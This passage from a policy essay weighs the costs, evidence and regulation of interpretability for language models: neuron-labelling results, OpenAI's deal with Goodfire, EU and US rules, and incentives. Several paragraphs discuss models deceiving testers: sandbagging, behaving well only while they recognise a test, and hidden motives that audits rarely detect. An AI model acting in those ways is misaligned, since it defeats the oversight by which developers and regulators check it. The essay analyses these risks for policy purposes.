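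Cammarata believes most neurons in language models have one job that expands to cover related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He looked at strong positive and strong negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. By his preliminary estimate, about 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations people include and what they count as one job.

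*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6. This model sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

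AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely relates to what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron had been strongly active.

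### Replies to the claim

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the essay would make the public too optimistic, since he estimates that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still unexplained. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed much.

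All three responded before the November measurements, which address part of Potts's objection but not Hilton's. A list of what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer, and Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question.

Goodfire's figure also looks less impressive across more models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

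| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire had also left alone a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons, the share Goodfire had kept rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought it down to 12%. So the original result holds in a weaker form, and the model can do without most of its neurons on any one token. The study doesn't test whether the remaining neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

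The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that the model has never seen. A safety team cares most about unusual inputs like these. The blogger also points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs.

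If the claim is right, a lab would not have to train an autoencoder, but it would still have to pay to label neurons. Gemma 3's largest model needs 286,000 neurons per token, or 21.5% of its total, which implies that it has about 1.3 million. At the 1.2 cents per label estimated for autoencoder features, labelling them all would cost about $16,000, compared with $360,000 for an autoencoder with 30 million features. Using agents to run experiments on each neuron would cost more, about $1.3 million if each neuron cost $1.

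Explaining a single 500-token answer would still involve 143 million important activations, far too many for a person to read, so a lab would have to trust AI agents to find the ones that matter. Cammarata and Tigges also work for a company that would benefit if more people thought models were readable, which is a reason to wait for the independent labelling study.

### How OpenAI's talks with Goodfire ended

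Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, read this research. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The two companies discussed a purchase or a partnership, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work (The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*).

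Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable in another way (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". They will report mostly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

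OpenAI decides what outsiders can see. Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who think the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These limits hamper an auditor more than a contractor who helps to debug training, though a contractor can also examine only the models and data that OpenAI provides.

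A completed purchase would have been the largest known payment for interpretability. Five billion dollars is 250 times the cost of the tools in the example, and about what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. But the price would have been a poor measure of what OpenAI will pay to control its models, because it would have included Goodfire's staff, its future sales to drug researchers and the value of keeping both from competitors. OpenAI might also have paid in shares. Finally, a lab can own an excellent interpretability team and still never delay a launch because of the team's findings.

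The talks show that OpenAI's leaders took interpretability seriously after a costly break-in, even though the company's report on the break-in never mentioned interpretability. Intel similarly set up its verification research group after the Pentium recall. Goodfire's refusal also fits the supplier's formula. It would probably have lost its other customers under OpenAI's ownership, and a single buyer would have had to justify the whole development cost.

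The partnership may be more informative than a sale because OpenAI can end it. If OpenAI keeps paying long after the break-in, or drops some of its existing checks because Goodfire's tools work better, that would be good evidence that the tools are worth their price.

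## Laws, commitments and incentives that could change the choice

OpenAI brought in Goodfire voluntarily. None of the main laws on advanced AI in Europe or the United States requires a lab to use interpretability, and several of the measures that might encourage it are voluntary. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it provides on a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
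| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law in force | Evaluators get activations "as appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nothing so far, but a regulator can add rules |
| US AI Action Plan | Government policy, with no duties for labs | Interpretability is a research priority |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No method named |

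### Europe: activations for evaluators

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these rules, for instance by demanding access to a model or recalling it. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be up to $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

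A company can comply by following a code of practice or by showing in some other way that it meets the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its chairs expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, never mentions interpretability by name, but several of its provisions affect the choice between interpretability and fine-tuning.

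Under the code's most direct provision, companies must give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output. Outside evaluators get the same access. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most risks, which is long enough to record activations and fit some probes. But the company first judges what access is appropriate. It can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. Once a model is on sale, the code provides for outside evaluators to get access to the model and its written reasoning, but doesn't list activations.

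Companies must also use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risk that models deceive their testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond common best practice. Anthropic's method of suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested might qualify. If the Commission agreed, other companies would have to use that method or a better one, so one lab's voluntary research could raise the legal standard for all of them.

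Under the code, companies may correct a model by fine-tuning it, but they must report the limits of their corrections. The code's example of such a limit is that training on bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify, which is one of the main arguments for looking at a model's internals. A company can meet the reporting requirement by describing the problem without solving it.

One exemption may even discourage labs from examining their models' internals. A lab can skip outside evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on some simple benchmarks and have no *known* differences from the earlier model that could materially increase the risk. A lab that compares the two models' internals might find such a difference and lose the exemption.

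### State laws that enforce a lab's own promises

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), says a framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. A company can meet all these duties without using interpretability.

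The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A lab that promises to audit every model's internals takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by promising only ordinary tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Dario Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility.

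An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A California Assembly analysis describes proposed amendments to the bill that would have required outside audits from 2028.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it requires large developers to publish risk management documents, follow them and report safety incidents. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in about 23 minutes. Fines this small hardly change *v*, the value of the failures that better fixes avoid, especially since they punish procedural violations rather than a model's bad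 behaviour.

New York is more likely to influence the choice through its regulators. The state's financial regulator has broad powers to write and enforce further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could require particular safeguards, such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The state might therefore be able to require activation monitoring without a new act, though nobody in the state government seems to have proposed it.

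Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Washington relies on voluntary promises

The federal government has shown more interest in interpretability as a research topic than as a requirement for developers. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, which helped fund seL4, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. This is a small part of the plan, which contains 103 recommendations according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

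In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the framework for reviewing these models. Until the framework is public, people outside the process can't tell whether reviewers may examine a model's activations or only its answers.

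Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the other three layers. The internal controls could include probes, but they could also include a second model that reads transcripts.

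In December the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and each company sets its own minimum standards. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that already runs probes could meet its commitments without buying anything new, and one that runs none could probably meet them too.

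Federal law could also weaken the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal that would override state AI laws to keep a single federal standard. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

### What the labs have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models. According to Mowshowitz, the new version drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. It also introduced a safety roadmap with public but non-binding goals. Amodei defends this change as necessary for flexibility.

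Anthropic's old commitment gave interpretability a possible commercial value. If the company had been unable to release a model without strong evidence that it was safe, a tool that supplied the evidence would have been worth the revenue from the release, which could be tens of millions of dollars a day. The tool loses this value once Anthropic can release the model without that evidence. But the commitment was always weaker than a law because Anthropic could withdraw it, and the company might have changed the policy the first time the policy delayed an important release.

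METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' safety policies. These policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commit the company to test for them, and prescribe protections against theft and misuse if a model comes close to a threshold. A company can keep promises like these with behavioural tests and ordinary security. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to relax its requirements under certain conditions if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

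The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific about models that might deceive their developers. It proposes automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and leaves the question of what to do once that stops working to further research. Google could use interpretability here, since written reasoning has become harder to monitor in some of the newest models, but the framework doesn't commit it to pay for any particular tool.

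### Do new rules protect the largest labs?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for stronger laws, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before labs use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every lab had to wait, an interpretability audit that fit within that period would cause no extra delay and give rivals no advantage.

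David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. It has some support, since the same tools would take a far larger share of a small lab's research budget than of OpenAI's. Mowshowitz adds that a leaked draft bill by Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

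However, 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and supported it only after the governor had signed it. This suggests they did not expect the law to protect them. The act also exempts smaller companies from its main duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule on interpretability could use the same limit, but it would then exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

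### Incentives and the break-even sum

A government could make interpretability more profitable without requiring it. The table applies possible incentives to the earlier example, in which the tools cost $20 million and each fix saves $150,000. In the formula, *F* is the fixed cost, *c_i* the cost of a fix made with the tools, *v* the value of the failures avoided and *B* a one-off commercial gain. The sizes of the incentives are invented, so the table shows how each one works but not which is strongest.

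| Incentive | Term | Assumed effect | Break-even fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 133 |
| Liability | *v* | The lab pays half of the $1 million of harm that each better fix would avoid | 31 |
| Insurance | *B* | Premiums fall by $6 million in total | 93 |
| Government purchasing | *B* | Contracts bring $15 million in extra profit | 33 |
| Public funding | *F* | The government pays for half of the tools | 67 |
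| Auditors' access | *F*, *v* | The lab must build $5 million of the tools for auditors anyway | 100 |
| Credit in a safety case | *c_i* | Each fix made with the tools needs $30,000 less testing | 111 |

**Liability.** The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was negligent, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This raises *v* for faults with identifiable victims, but less so for a model that slightly flatters millions of people, because few of them could prove harm.

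Liability can also discourage a lab from looking inside its models. The directive generally excuses a maker if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Better interpretability tools would weaken that defence for the whole industry, and a lab's records of what it saw inside a model could help the people suing it. A court could reduce this disincentive by treating a failure to look as evidence against the lab. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google mostly avoided questions about whether companies should be liable.

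Insurers can charge a lab every year for a risk that may be far off. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, which gave its customers a reason to keep them safe. An AI insurer could similarly offer a discount to a lab that runs probes on its agents. The main objection is that there is no long record of AI accidents from which insurers could learn which precautions work, as they did from frequent boiler explosions. Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest risks, as Anthropic has warned its investors. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy private cover up to a limit and share the cost of larger accidents, but that took an act of Congress.

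**Government purchasing.** A government can set conditions on the models it buys without regulating anyone else. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. An agency could similarly ask for evidence from inside a model before using it in a weapon or a benefits office. But federal contracts may be too small to persuade the largest labs. Also in July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts to four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, only slightly more than Anthropic now takes in each day. The order also shows that a buyer can easily demand a quality, such as neutrality, without any agreement on how to measure it.

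**Public funding of shared tools.** New York has announced a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University. The state wants it to bring together more than 80 researchers, evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' safety frameworks. That is almost three times the cost of the $20 million set of tools, but the centre also has many other things to fund. Publicly funded tools would help small labs most. However, a public centre can pay to develop a method but needs the lab's cooperation to fit it to a closed model. Taxpayers might also pay for research that Anthropic or Google could easily afford.

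**Auditors' access.** Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find risks that its answers don't reveal. If a lab has to build a secure way for outsiders to read activations, its own staff can use that system too, so the remaining fixed cost falls. Auditors also raise *v* when they find faults that the lab missed. The EU code is the closest precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the code's terms with the practices of eight developers.

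The usual objection to deep access is security, since each additional person who has it is another way a model could leak. Tlaie and Farrell discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluation, which would let outsiders run experiments without holding a copy of the model. Ensuring that the auditors themselves are good is harder. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited audits of AI, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because the field has no agreed test of competence.

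**Credit for internal evidence.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If a regulator accepted safety cases that used evidence from a model's internals in place of some tests, each fix made with interpretability tools would cost less. Aviation has a similar rule in DO-333, and the EU code has the beginnings of one. Its preamble says that if companies show equal or better safety by more efficient means, those means deserve recognition as advances in the state of the art, but it doesn't explain how a company would apply for this recognition. The danger is that a lab would replace a good behavioural test with an impressive account of the model's internals that nobody can check.

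### The case against requiring a method

A legislator might require labs to use interpretability instead of relying on incentives. The best argument against this is that the tools aren't ready for a standard. A regulator writing one in 2024 would probably have chosen sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025. Every lab would then have had to keep paying for them until the regulator revised the standard. Revisions can be slow. Aircraft makers waited 19 years for DO-178C to replace DO-178B, a standard for aviation software.

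A mandate could also produce reports that reassure people without being accurate. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden motive, and that an audit never raises a false alarm but finds the motive only 13% of the time, about as often as natural language autoencoders revealed one in Anthropic's contest between audit methods. The chance that a model with a clean report has a hidden motive is

(0.1 × 0.87) / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) ≈ 8.8%

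The audit lowered the risk only from 10% to 8.8%, but a company could truthfully announce that its model had passed a mandatory inspection of its internals. Labs would also have a reason to choose tools and auditors that rarely find anything, or to train a model until a required probe no longer detected a problem.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the alternative, a rule about outcomes, is hard to enforce. A regulator can require that a model never sabotages its users' work, but it has to find out whether the model does so. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and Anthropic's audits suggest that such recognition explains part of Claude's good behaviour. More realistic tests and monitoring after release would help, although monitoring may reveal a fault only after it has done harm. A regulator therefore needs some evidence besides good behaviour in a test.

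This reply makes a convincing case that evidence is needed, but not that it has to come from interpretability. A rule could require labs to show that their test results carry over to real use and let them choose how, roughly as the EU code's provision on deceptive models already does. Anthropic's use of steering would be one inexpensive way to comply. A regulator could also require any lab that relies on an interpretability tool to publish how often the tool finds faults that other people have planted. If a tool found no problems in a model but caught only 13% of planted faults, the lab would have to include both results in the same report.

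Regulators could also require companies to keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, without prescribing how to investigate it. Investigators could then examine the model years later with better tools than today's. After the Hugging Face break-in, the main model involved was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. The EU code requires companies to keep documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but it doesn't mention keeping the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month at the storage price used earlier. Protecting the copy from theft would cost more, but still far less than a set of interpretability tools.
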